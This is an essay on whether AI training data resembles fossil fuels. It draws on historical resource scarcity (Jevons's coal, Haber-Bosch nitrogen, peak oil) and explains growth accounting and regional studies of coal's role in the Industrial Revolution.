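Sutskever made his "fossil fuel" remark in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where he looked back on ten years of work. According to The Decoder, he said that hardware, data centres and algorithms were still improving but that data was not keeping pace, because "we have but one internet". He called this "peak data". He wanted to persuade researchers to look beyond ever larger pre-training runs, and suggested agents, synthetic data and using more computation when a model answers.

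Four months earlier, the historian Niall Ferguson and his co-author John-Clark Levin had used a comparison with oil to argue that data would not run out. Their article, *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (2024), was a response to people who expected an AI bust. They pointed out that some oil costs more to extract than other oil. Companies pumped only the oil that was easy to reach when prices were low before the 1973 embargo, then drilled deeper and learned to extract oil from shale as prices rose.

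On this view, free and tidy web data is like oil near the surface. The deeper reserves include company databases, medical records, bad scans of handwriting, and archives such as the Smithsonian's, which is about 90% undigitised. Ferguson and Levin think the largest reserve is information that nobody records yet, such as the hand movements of surgeons. A model that can do professional work would be very valuable, so they expect developers to pay for this material and data brokers to speculate in it, as investors once did in mineral rights.

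In both comparisons, cheap data is running out and synthetic data is expected to help. They differ on whether expensive data can replace cheap data. The answer depends on facts about data, so a comparison with oil can't settle it.

Ferguson and Levin have been right about the direction so far, since developers now pay heavily for expert demonstrations and RL environments, but they were too confident about the amount of data. They cite estimates that search engines can't reach 96% to 99.8% of online data, which would make the total 25 to 500 times larger than the visible part. Training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, so even if all of that data were good text, which it isn't, it would last only about four to seven more years. World oil consumption grew by about 7% a year in the decades before 1973. At that rate, a stock ten times larger lasts 34 years longer, which is enough time to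 find new fields and invent new drills, but at the growth rate of training sets it lasts less than three years longer.

They also compare synthetic data to alternative energy, which they say is "fast eroding the dominance of fossil fuels". In 2024, fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy, and coal consumption reached a record. New sources of energy have so far mostly added to the old ones instead of replacing them. This may be a better parallel for synthetic data, because rewritten text has worked best in experiments when researchers mixed it with the original.

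### Where text resembles fuel, and where it doesn't

Burning coal uses it up, but text remains available after training, and any number of developers can train on copies of it. Text does become less useful to a model that has already trained on it several times, but the next model can still be trained on all of it.

"Peak data" therefore suggests the wrong shape. After an oil field peaks, its output falls. After developers have used all the good web text, the supply for later models stays level or grows slowly as people write more, and better methods still add to what those models learn. The Decoder makes a related point, that the limit Sutskever probably had in mind is the knowledge in the text, since copying a file adds none. Text in this respect is more like farmland than fuel. The amount is nearly fixed, the quality varies, and farmers can use the same field every year, though each extra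 hour of work on it yields less. (Publishers can still close their sites, as a landowner can fence a field.)

The comparison with oil is closer for costs, although the cost of data rises much more steeply. The most expensive oil on the market costs perhaps ten times as much to produce as the cheapest. Web text costs developers almost nothing, while text from experts paid $150 an hour costs nearly 5 cents a token. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost about $700 billion. Developers can therefore pay for more data for particular skills, but not for another dataset the size of the web.

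Barrels of refined oil are fairly interchangeable, but tokens are not, since a developer could have trillions of them and still lack the few million that a particular job requires. The comparison with oil therefore works well for the quantity of data and tolerably for its quality, but oil has no good counterpart to data's coverage of different jobs.

Steam engines helped produce more coal by draining deeper mines. Models help produce data in a similar way when they filter web pages or transcribe recordings. Models can also write new training text, whereas engines can't make coal. In chess, the rules supply everything needed to generate useful games. But if a model writes a thousand case reports on Lawrence's rare disease, the reports contain no observations of new patients. They might help another model learn more from the real cases, and a model might even guess at a symptom that no doctor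 has noted, but someone would have to check the guess on patients.

### Jevons and British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's prosperity rested on cheap coal and could not last, and that the country would "contract to her former littleness". As telecomlive.in's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* summarises his argument, miners could always dig deeper, but deeper coal would cost more, and manufacturers would lose out to countries whose coal lay near the surface.

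Jevons noted that British coal output was growing by about 3.5% a year from 84 million tons in 1861. A century of such growth would increase it 31-fold to 2.6 billion tons a year, which he thought impossible. Training sets growing 2.4 times a year increase by the same factor in under four years. Jevons was right that the trend would break. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and was below 200 million in 1961. The United States had also overtaken Britain as a coal producer by 1900, much as he feared.

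Jevons was wrong about the consequences, because Britain kept getting richer while it mined less coal. New domestic deposits contributed only a little. Growth in demand slowed, engines and furnaces improved, and oil, gas and nuclear power replaced coal over most of a century. Jevons had considered petroleum but dismissed it as a scarcer and less certain fuel. Britain still had usable coal underground when it closed its last deep mine in 2015.

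Jevons is better known for claiming that using coal more efficiently would make the problem worse. In Scotland, a new kind of blast furnace cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds. Iron became so cheap that output rose about thirtyfold, and the industry's coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked it to argue that cheaper AI would be used far more.

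This reverses Lawrence's lesson, since a better engine increased the demand for coal. A better learning method would increase the demand for data only if it made enough new uses worthwhile. Suppose a model needs $100,000 of expert data to learn one kind of job, and 50 kinds of job are valuable enough to justify the expense, so developers spend $5 million. A new method then needs only a tenth of the data, which reduces the cost to $10,000 per job. Total spending on data would double to $10 million if 1,000 jobs were worth it at that price, but would fall to $2 million if only 200 were.

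Training on a web page doesn't remove it from the web, so Jevons's fear that more efficient use of coal would exhaust the mines sooner doesn't apply to text. Where demand for data does rise, the main effect is that more experts get paid to write or demonstrate something.

### Crookes, Haber and nitrogen from the air

In 1898, the chemist William Crookes, then president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, warned that the world would run short of wheat by around 1931. Higher yields required nitrogen fertiliser, much of which came from a limited stock of nitrate in the Chilean desert. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but plants can't use it in that form. Along with his forecast, Crookes called on chemists to find a new method of converting it into a form plants could use.

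In 1909, Fritz Haber showed in a laboratory that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia under high pressure with a suitable catalyst:

N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the German company BASF then had to build steel vessels that could withstand about 200 times atmospheric pressure. They tested thousands of catalysts before settling on a cheap one based on iron. Their first factory opened in 1913, fifteen years after the warning. During the First World War, Germany expanded production quickly because it needed explosives and the British navy had cut it off from Chile.

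The Haber-Bosch process is the best precedent for the hope that a new method can end a shortage, but it did little to avert the wheat shortage Crookes had predicted. By 1931, wheat was so plentiful that prices had collapsed. Crookes had underestimated how much new land farmers would plough up in Canada, Argentina and Australia, and most of those farmers did not use much synthetic fertiliser until after 1945. The process also replaced one resource with another, since making the hydrogen required large amounts of coal and later natural gas. Many data-saving techniques likewise work by using more compute.

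Synthetic data resembles synthetic ammonia in that both are manufactured versions of something people once had to find. But text from a model is not a perfect substitute for text from a person, whereas nitrogen from BASF's plant at Oppau feeds a crop as well as nitrogen from Chile. Bosch's team could also measure within hours whether a catalyst made ammonia, and developers have no such quick test for most office work.

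### Peak oil and shale

Ferguson and Levin say that new extraction methods have proved "generations" of peak-oil predictions wrong. The most famous prediction held up for decades. In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about half that by 2008. It then rose again and passed the old record in 2018.

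Geologists had long known about the oil and gas in shale, but there was no cheap way to release it. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett shale in 1981 and took about 17 years to find a cheap mixture of water and sand for cracking the rock. Other companies combined this with horizontal drilling and moved from gas to oil in the late 2000s, when a barrel cost around $100. The relief therefore came from a combination of known deposits, a new method and a high price. In the preceding decades, the United States had mainly relied on imports and a large new field in Alaska.

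Hubbert's forecast for world oil production failed. He expected a peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but production that year was more than twice as high. Yet the International Energy Agency reported in 2018 that output of conventional crude, the kind Hubbert had in mind, had peaked in 2008. Forecasts like his can be roughly right about one grade of a resource under one set of methods and still predict the total poorly. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimated the stock of high-quality text, and developers passed that estimate almost on schedule and carried on.

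| Warning | What relieved the shortage | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| British coal (Jevons, 1865) | Slower growth in demand, better engines, then other fuels | Output rose for another 48 years, and replacement took most of a century |
| Nitrogen for wheat (Crookes, 1898) | New farmland first, later a new method | 15 years to the first factory, about 50 to heavy use on farms |
| American oil (Hubbert, 1956) | Imports and new fields, later a new method for known deposits | 48 years from the 1970 peak to a higher annual output |

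New methods mattered in all three cases, but they spread slowly, and other supplies usually made up the shortfall in the meantime. AI developers can't count on having that much time if their use of training data keeps growing at its old rate. They may not need it, because software spreads faster than blast furnaces did and because progress slows but doesn't reverse when the supply of text stops growing.

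### The shortages that people forget

Writers tend to pick these cases because they did not end in disaster. The collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland is a less comforting example. Sonar and factory trawlers hastened it by letting fleets catch more cod in the short run. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work, and three decades later the stock had still not returned to its former size. People elsewhere ate other fish, so the collapse hardly affected the world as a whole. Jevons, too, was worried about Britain rather than mankind. A shortage of data could similarly ruin one company's plans, or one field such as medicine, while AI as a whole keeps improving.

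A fairer test of whether ingenuity overcomes scarcity would fix the cases in advance. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, after allowing for inflation. Simon won, and people who doubt forecasts of scarcity have cited the bet ever since. But in 2010, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most of the ten-year periods since 1900. Higher prices don't mean that a metal has run out, but they do show that the usual account of ingenuity overcoming scarcity depends a good deal on the dates chosen.

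### More than horsepower

Tamay Besiroglu draws a different lesson from the Industrial Revolution. In April 2025, he and Ege Erdil, former Epoch AI researchers who had just co-founded Mechanize, appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in their company. Besiroglu said that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and he thinks these changes may have mattered as much.

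Horsepower here stands for intelligence rather than training data. The remark is still relevant to whether a single factor limits progress, because if many changes depend on one another, more of any one of them achieves little. Besiroglu gave reasoning models as an example, saying that they look easy in hindsight, but that developers in 2015 would first have needed tens of trillions of tokens, tens of thousands of chips and much cheaper ways of running a model.

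He and Erdil estimated that AI had gained one major ability about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in compute, and that only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase was affordable. At the old rate, that increase would yield roughly one more major ability, though the count depends on what qualifies as major. Erdil also doubted that AI was close to playing an unfamiliar, newly released video game. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that example, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones.

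Both men nevertheless expect extremely fast economic growth eventually, and they have used the Industrial Revolution to argue for it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) thought AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as industrialisation did. Their main reason was that developers can add AI workers much faster than a human population grows. An economy growing at 3% a year would then grow at 30%, doubling its output in under three years.

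The economist Matt Clancy is more sceptical. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, he argued that AI would not cause a sharp break with past growth rates. History gives him some support, because growth accelerated very slowly during the Industrial Revolution. By Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9% from then until 1870, and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. It took well over a century for growth to speed up tenfold. British wages did not keep pace with output per worker until after the middle of the 19th century, according to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for the size of the acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind, but not for one within a decade or two. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* likewise concludes that the long record offers less reason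 to expect a growth explosion than people often suppose.

One reply is that the speed of the first transition is a poor guide to the speed of the next. *Explosive growth from substitution* attributes the takeoff to the end of the economy's dependence on land, and suggests that AI could end its dependence on labour. The current growth rate would then be very weak evidence of how fast growth could become. If text resembles farmland, a similar question for training data is how easily developers can replace it.

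## How growth accounting separates inputs from innovation

Growth accounting is economists' standard tool for judging how much growth depends on particular inputs. It splits the growth of output into a part that extra inputs explain and a residual. The residual is the growth of total factor productivity, which people often read as innovation. The "algorithmic progress" that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models is the same kind of residual.

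### The equation

Suppose a country's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings, railways) and its labour L:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

A stands for everything else that makes the inputs productive. Taking logarithms and comparing one year with the next turns the powers into multipliers:

growth of Y = a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L + growth of A

Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour directly, but not A. To find a, economists assume that firms compete and pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output. Capital's share of national income then equals a. If capital earns 40% of income, 1% more capital adds 0.4% to output. Economists calculate the growth of A by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output.

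In the British accounts in Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, output grew by 2.4% a year from 1831 to 1873, capital by about 2.25% and labour by 1.25%. With a weight of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, capital contributed 0.9 percentage points of growth and labour 0.75, which leaves a residual of 0.75. If the residual is interpreted as innovation, innovation accounts for 31% of growth.

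The residual accounts for a different share of growth in output per worker, which grew by 1.15% a year. Extra capital per worker explains 0.4 percentage points of that growth, and the residual explains the same 0.75 points, or 65% of the total. Both percentages are correct, so a claim about innovation's share of growth means little unless it is clear which kind of growth it refers to.

### Solow's residual and how it shrank

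Robert Solow made the method famous in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). He found that American output per hour of work, outside farming and government, rose from 62 cents in 1909 to $1.28 in 1949 at constant prices. By his calculation, A had risen by 81%. Without that rise, output per hour in 1949 would have been only about 70 cents. Extra capital therefore explained 8 of the 65 cents gained, or about an eighth, and the residual explained the other seven-eighths. (On the logarithmic scale that AI researchers use, the residual's share is 83%.)

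Solow called this residual "technical change", but he used the term for anything that raised output from the same capital and hours, including better education. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large residual a year earlier, called it a "measure of our ignorance".

Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches tried to reduce that ignorance in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967). They argued that much of the residual came from measuring inputs badly. A total of hours worked counts a surgeon's hour the same as a porter's, so they weighted each kind of labour by its pay. Suppose a firm buys 100 hours at $10 and 100 hours at $20, and later 50 hours at $10 and 150 at $20. Total hours haven't changed, but labour input weighted by pay has risen by 17%. If labour has a weight of 0.6, about 10 percentage points of growth move from the residual to inputs.

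They treated capital in a similar way. A machine that wears out in five years has to earn more each year than a building of the same price, so a shift from buildings to machines counts as more capital. They also allowed for machines running more hours. With these corrections, inputs explained 97% of the growth in American private output from 1945 to 1965, up from 52%.

The result was partly overstated. Edward Denison, another growth accountant, criticised the adjustment for machine hours, which relied on thin evidence from electric motors in manufacturing. Jorgenson and Griliches later reduced the adjustment, which restored some of the residual. But economists accepted the main point, and official productivity statistics now often adjust for the quality of labour and capital.

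Better measurement can't settle whether a quality improvement is an input or an innovation. A better machine is an input to production, but somebody had to invent it. AI researchers have the same problem with filtered web text, which is training data improved by a filtering method.

### Singapore's missing productivity

East Asia's rapid growth led to the best-known dispute over the method. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young estimated that from the mid-1960s to about 1990, productivity grew by 2.3% a year in Hong Kong, 2.1% in Taiwan, 1.7% in South Korea and only 0.2% in Singapore, although Singapore's output grew by almost 9% a year.

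Singapore's inputs had grown greatly. The employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Paul Krugman drew on Young's earlier work and compared Singapore to the Soviet Union. He argued that both had grown by mobilising inputs, and that such growth has to slow down. Singapore couldn't nearly double the employed share of its population again, because almost everyone would have to be employed.

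Chang-Tai Hsieh checked these results using prices instead of quantities, in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002). All output ends up as somebody's income, so Y = rK + wL, where r is the return on a unit of capital and w is the wage. It follows that

growth of A = a × growth of r + (1 − a) × growth of w

If capital and labour each receive half of income, and wages rise by 4% a year while the return on capital stays the same, productivity is growing by 2% a year. This is because a country that only adds machines should earn less from each new one. If returns hold steady and wages still rise, something else must be making the inputs more productive.

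Hsieh found that returns in Singapore had held steady. His estimate of its productivity growth was more than two percentage points a year higher than the estimate from quantities, enough to bring Singapore roughly level with Hong Kong. The difference was one point for Taiwan and close to zero for South Korea and Hong Kong.

The two methods use the same identity, so with perfect data they would agree. Singapore's official investment figures may be too high, as Hsieh suspected, or the returns he observed may not represent what most capital earned. Young disputed an early version of Hsieh's calculation. Krugman's argument about the limits of mobilising inputs holds whichever estimate is right, but it is unclear how far it applied to Singapore.

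### What steam engines saved

Economic historians have used similar methods to judge single inventions. They often calculate an invention's social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work by the next-best means. Robert Fogel, who pioneered the approach, estimated that canals and roads could have replaced America's railways in 1890 at a cost of about 5% of GDP.

Nick von Tunzelmann applied this method to steam in *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978). He estimated that replacing all of Britain's stationary steam engines with water and wind power in 1800 would have cost 0.2% of national income, according to Bottomley's *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (2024). James Watt's invention alone saved even less, because only some of the engines were his and Newcomen's older design could have done much of their work.

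The estimate relied on a count of 1,330 engines built in the 18th century. Later research found about 2,500, but even doubling the saving would leave it below half a percent.

Crafts extended the analysis to 1910 and put it into the growth-accounting equation. Steam could raise growth in two ways: through more engines per worker, weighted by the small share of income that engines earned, and through cheaper power from each engine. Take the second effect from 1870 to 1910. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £7.90 a year at the start and £4.00 at the end, after allowing for inflation. A saving of £3.90 on each of the 9.66 million horsepower in use comes to £37.7 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. More engines per worker added another 0.09. He made similar calculations for railways:

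| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, in points of yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts (2004) dated steam's peak contribution to growth to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. As late as 1830, British industry got no more power from steam than from water. Steam power became much cheaper only when engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure engines, which burned about 60% less coal per horsepower than Watt's.

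Output per worker grew by only 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so a contribution of 0.38 points from steam would be about a third of that growth. This seems a great deal for one technology, although Crafts stresses that steam never dominated growth. The estimate leaves out spillovers, such as factories that reorganised their work or moved closer together because they had steam.

The table counts new engines as capital, although each was also an innovation put to use. A separate article, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004), credits technology with improvements that arrive as new equipment. By that definition, technological change explains the whole acceleration of British labour productivity, even though steam's contribution was still small and late. Whether growth is attributed to capital or innovation can therefore depend on the definition used.

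Bottomley questions the data and the counterfactual. British estimates of steam power in 1870 rely on factory returns that may have missed up to half of manufacturing employment. In Suffolk, the returns counted 630 silk workers, while the census a few months later counted 1,708. His survey of the county found far more steam power than earlier estimates had. If the national figures for 1850 to 1870 were only half the true values, stationary engines would have contributed roughly 0.24 points instead of 0.12, which is still modest.

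His other objection is harder to answer with a correction. Calculating a social saving requires assuming that water or wind could have done the work at some price, but he found cases in Suffolk where only steam would do, even for quite small machines. Without a next-best method, there is no alternative cost to compare with the cost of steam.

### Britain without its coal

Steam power is a poor guide to coal's importance because most coal was used for heat. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal in 1800. Clark and Jacks estimated the value of coal itself in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, a draft of an article they published in 2007.

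They first asked whether better mining techniques had made the coal boom possible. Yearly output from the coalfields of north-east England grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, but the inflation-adjusted price at the mine rose slightly. This could mean either that miners had always been able to dig more at about the same cost, or that a stream of inventions kept the cost from rising sharply.

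To tell these apart, they looked at what mine operators paid landowners for each ton. A landowner who expects coal to become scarce does better to leave cheap coal in the ground to sell later, unless someone offers a high rent now. In their simulation of steeply rising costs, rents in the 1740s would have been 42% of the price at the mine. Actual rents were about a tenth of the simulated rents. Landowners evidently did not expect scarcity, so miners could probably have dug far more coal much earlier if customers had wanted it.

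Clark and Jacks then estimated what England would have lost in three imagined cases:

| Imagined change | Estimated cost to England |
|---|---|
| Mining becomes no more efficient after the 1760s | 0.2% of output in the 1860s |
| All the coal lies overseas, for example in Ireland or the Netherlands | 3.9% of GDP in extra transport, plus 0.1% to 0.2% in lost rents |
| Europe has no accessible coal, and people burn imported wood | Up to 2% of GDP for homes in the 1860s, plus at least 4% for industry if it used as much energy |

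Efficiency in coal mining grew by 0.1% a year and coal made up 1.6% of GDP, so mining added 0.0016 percentage points a year to national growth, or less than 0.2% in a century. By comparison, one estimate is that income per person in the 1860s would have been at least 23% lower without the advances in textiles.

The third figure deserves much less trust. Growing enough firewood for English homes alone would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all of the country's farmland. Homes used about 35% of the coal, so replacing all the coal with wood would have taken around 70 million acres, more than twice the area of England. Clark and Jacks assume that forests around the Baltic and in Canada could have supplied wood for about the cost of English firewood plus shipping. They concede that this much demand would probably have raised the price, and that ironmaking would probably have moved abroad. They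 call their conclusion for this case only an interesting suggestion.

Soft Machines objects that their analysis, though rigorous, answers the wrong question. That objection is fair for the first case, which measures progress in mining rather than the value of having coal, but less fair for the other two. The numbers also fit poorly with regional evidence, since O'Rourke and Fernihough, in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, find that being near coal strongly affected the size of European cities.

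### Why a cheap input can still be necessary

Growth accounting weights an input by its share of costs, which measures only the effect of a small change. If a bakery spends 1% of its budget on water, then 1% less water reduces output by about 0.01%, but losing all its water would reduce output by far more than 1%. Water is a small expense because it is plentiful. Developers of language models similarly depend on web text, even though it is cheap.

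An abundant input can also make other inputs worth having. If a mill owner buys more looms because coal is cheap, growth accounting counts their contribution under capital, even though the owner might never have bought them without the coal. Crafts says his figures don't show how much faster Britain grew because of steam, since that would require knowing how much other capital people would have accumulated without it.

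Solow's equation doesn't include energy. If a country gets richer because energy becomes plentiful, the gain appears either as extra capital or in the residual, where it is easy to mistake for the effect of an invention.

### Energy in Sweden

Stern and Kander (2012), in *The role of energy in the industrial revolution and modern economic growth*, added energy to the equation and tested the result on two centuries of Swedish data. They counted firewood, fodder and workers' food as energy, as well as coal, oil and electricity. The value of this energy fell from about 90% of Sweden's GDP in 1800 to just over 10% in 2000.

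A formula like Solow's can't reproduce that fall, because it keeps each input's share of costs constant. Its elasticity of substitution is 1, so if energy becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use about 10% less of it relative to those inputs, and energy's share of spending doesn't change. With an elasticity below 1, firms can't cut back as much, so energy's share rises when energy is scarce and falls when it is abundant.

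Stern and Kander therefore used a formula in which the elasticity, σ, can take any value:

Y = [v × V^φ + e × (q × E)^φ]^(1/φ), with φ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is the amount of energy, and q is how much the economy gets out of each unit. V combines labour (L) and capital (K) as Solow did: (p × L)^0.75 × K^0.25, where p is the productivity of labour. The constants v and e are fixed weights. In their 2011 working paper, Stern and Kander estimated σ at between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on the statistical method.

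Their formula is simpler with σ at two-thirds, which makes φ equal to −1/2. Let both weights be one half, and let E include any gains in q. Then

Y = 1/(0.5/√V + 0.5/√E)²

With V and E both at 1, output is 1. Four times as much labour and capital raises it to only 1.78, and no amount of labour and capital can raise it above 4. Now suppose the country discovers a hundred times as much energy:

| Labour and capital | Energy | Output | Energy's share of costs | Gain from doubling energy | Gain from doubling labour and capital |
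|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.78 | 67% | 54% | 23% |
| 4 | 100 | 11.1 | 17% | 11% | 75% |

Energy is the binding constraint when it is scarce, but adding more hardly helps once it is abundant. An economist who knew only the second row might therefore conclude that energy had never mattered much. Applying its 17% share to the loss of all the extra energy would predict a 54% fall in output, whereas the formula gives a fall of 84%.

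To measure what energy had done for Sweden, Stern and Kander simulated its economy with one source of growth switched off at a time. These are the results for GDP per person, as a percentage of the level in the full simulation:

| Held at its 1800 level | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of energy | 69% | 42% |
| Quality of energy (for example, electricity instead of firewood) | 100% | 79% |
| Productivity of energy use | 35% | 24% |
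| All three | 19% | 1% |
| Productivity of labour | 117% | 33% |

With all three held back, the simulated Swedes end up poorer than in 1800, because a population almost four times as large has to share the same amount of energy. Stern and Kander don't consider this realistic. In a real shortage, people would have had fewer children, emigrated or looked harder for ways to save fuel, but the simulation keeps population growth, saving and invention as they actually were.

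The model seems to fit the 19th century poorly. It implies that labour became less productive between 1850 and 1900, which is why Sweden does better in 1900 when labour productivity is held constant. The figures for capital and labour before 1850 are largely guesses. Energy's share of costs may also have fallen for another reason, such as a shift from energy-intensive farms and households to modern industry. Stern and Kander think this can't explain the whole fall, but they admit that a two-sector explanation is hard to rule out. The estimated elasticity is decent evidence that energy was hard to replace, but the percentages in the table are best read as a rough guide to each factor's importance.

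Even so, in the simulation, Sweden would have lost far more up to 1900 without better ways of using energy, such as improved stoves, steam engines and iron furnaces, than without additional energy. A follow-up study, *Economic growth and the transition from traditional to modern energy in Sweden* (Kander and Stern, 2014), found that better use of traditional fuels at first contributed more to growth than better use of modern ones, although modern techniques improved faster.

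The corrected scaling law for language models has nearly the same form as the Swedish formula. If both exponents were 0.36, close to the fitted values, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and training tokens would be 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. A larger model can therefore replace missing text only up to a point, much as extra machines could only partly replace missing energy. A more sample-efficient learning method corresponds to a rise in q. Data could therefore be the binding constraint on language models even if better methods were the most effective way to relax it.

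## What regional studies find about coal, wages and skills

Growth accounts treat Britain as a single economy, so economists who use them have to imagine the country without coal. Regional studies avoid some of this guesswork by comparing towns on coalfields with towns hundreds of kilometres away. Many of these towns existed long before anyone had a steam engine or smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal. If the towns near coal began to grow faster only once people had these technologies, coal probably contributed to their growth.

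Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose two towns each had 10,000 people in 1750, and by 1900 the one near coal had 60,000 and the distant one had 40,000. Both grew at least fourfold, which could have many causes, such as better food or fewer epidemics. Economists would attribute only the extra factor of 1.5 to coal.

### European cities, 1300 to 1900

O'Rourke and Fernihough made this comparison for 2,147 European cities. They collected population figures at intervals of 50 or 100 years and measured the straight-line distance in kilometres from each city to the nearest of 124 major coalfields. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

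ln(population) = city effect + year effect + b × ln(10,000/distance) × after

where "after" is 1 for years after 1750 and 0 for earlier ones. The city effect covers whatever made a city permanently large, such as being a capital, and the year effect covers growth that all cities shared. The number b is how much more nearness to coal mattered after 1750 than before. They also allowed for such things as access to the Atlantic, land suitable for potatoes, and the state each city belonged to in each period.

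Mining companies may have opened coalfields near cities that were already growing, which would make coal look more important than it was. Much of Europe's coal lies in rock from the Carboniferous period, which ended about 300 million years ago, and cities could not have influenced where that rock lies. O'Rourke and Fernihough therefore predicted each city's nearness to coal from its nearness to this rock, and used only the predicted nearness in their comparison.

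The table converts their estimates for each date into the size advantage of a city over a similar one ten times farther from coal, compared with any advantage it had in 1500:

| Year | All cities | Without the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 3% | 6% |
| 1700 | −6% | −7% |
| 1750 | 18% | 17% |
| 1800 | 44% | 29% |
| 1850 | 50% | 28% |
| 1900 | 75% | 73% |

The figures up to 1750 could all be due to chance, so coal had no clear effect on city size before the new technologies spread. Outside the United Kingdom, only the figure for 1900 is statistically significant, which fits the slow spread of British methods to the Continent. But the estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for all cities in 1900 of about 26% to 142%.

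O'Rourke and Fernihough's best-known estimate is that coal-using technologies explained around 60% of the growth of European cities from 1750 to 1900 (at least 60% in an early version of the paper). They calculated how large each city would have been in 1900 without the coal term in their equation, then added up the results. The exact figure is 65% for all cities and 52% without the United Kingdom. It falls to 40% for all cities in a model that allows neighbouring cities to affect each other's growth.

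This percentage is much less trustworthy than the table. The coal term is zero only when the distance is 10,000 kilometres, so removing the term amounts to moving every city that far from coal. O'Rourke and Fernihough chose the 10,000 for convenience. Had they chosen 1,000, b would be the same, but every imagined city would be 57% larger. If the cities' total population grew five- or sixfold over the period, coal's share would drop from 65% to about 40%. Another odd result is that coal explains 106% of the growth if the calculation starts in 1850. The abstract of the 2021 journal article gives no percentage.

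Without the geological step, b is less than half as large for all cities and only about a fifth as large outside the United Kingdom. O'Rourke and Fernihough attribute the difference to measurement error. Straight-line distance ignores hills and waterways, and their map doesn't show how much coal a field held or how good it was. Such errors weaken an estimate, and the geological step can correct for them. But Carboniferous rock often contains iron ore too, so some of the larger effect may come from the ore.

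However, their sample leaves out towns that were still tiny in 1800. Middlesbrough, near the coalfield of north-east England, was a hamlet then and had about 90,000 people a century later. Including such towns would probably strengthen the case for coal.

### English counties and their mechanics

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, reached a very different conclusion about England. They tried to explain why some of its 41 counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s and others did not. They found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little.

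The importance of skill is clearest in the machines. Any competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but Richard Arkwright's later spinning machine had metal rollers and gears that had to mesh precisely. Insurers divided a mill's equipment into "millwright's work", which supplied the power, and "clockmaker's work", which was the machinery. One mill's 1799 policy covered £350 of millwright's work and £950 of clockmaker's work.

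No census recorded skills in the 18th century, so in their 2020 discussion paper, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda used the 1851 census to count men in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men would have started an apprenticeship at about 14, in the late 1790s or soon after. The researchers assigned each man to his county of birth, so that a mechanic who had moved to Lancashire for a mill job did not count as part of Lancashire's original supply.

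They then compared this measure with the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. Other things equal, a county with 10% more mechanics had a textile share about 21% larger. The share was about 44% smaller where farm wages had been 10% higher in the 1760s. Skill, wages and the size of nearby markets together accounted for 70% of the differences between counties. Gloucestershire, for example, led the English woollen industry in the mid-18th century but had few mechanics, and by 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had taken its place.

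Kelly and colleagues explain the effect of wages through farming. Where the soil was poor, wages were low and people took up manufacturing, and better roads and waterways let them buy food from elsewhere. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the economic historian Robert Allen's theory that high wages and cheap coal encouraged mechanisation, at least when his theory is applied to differences within England.

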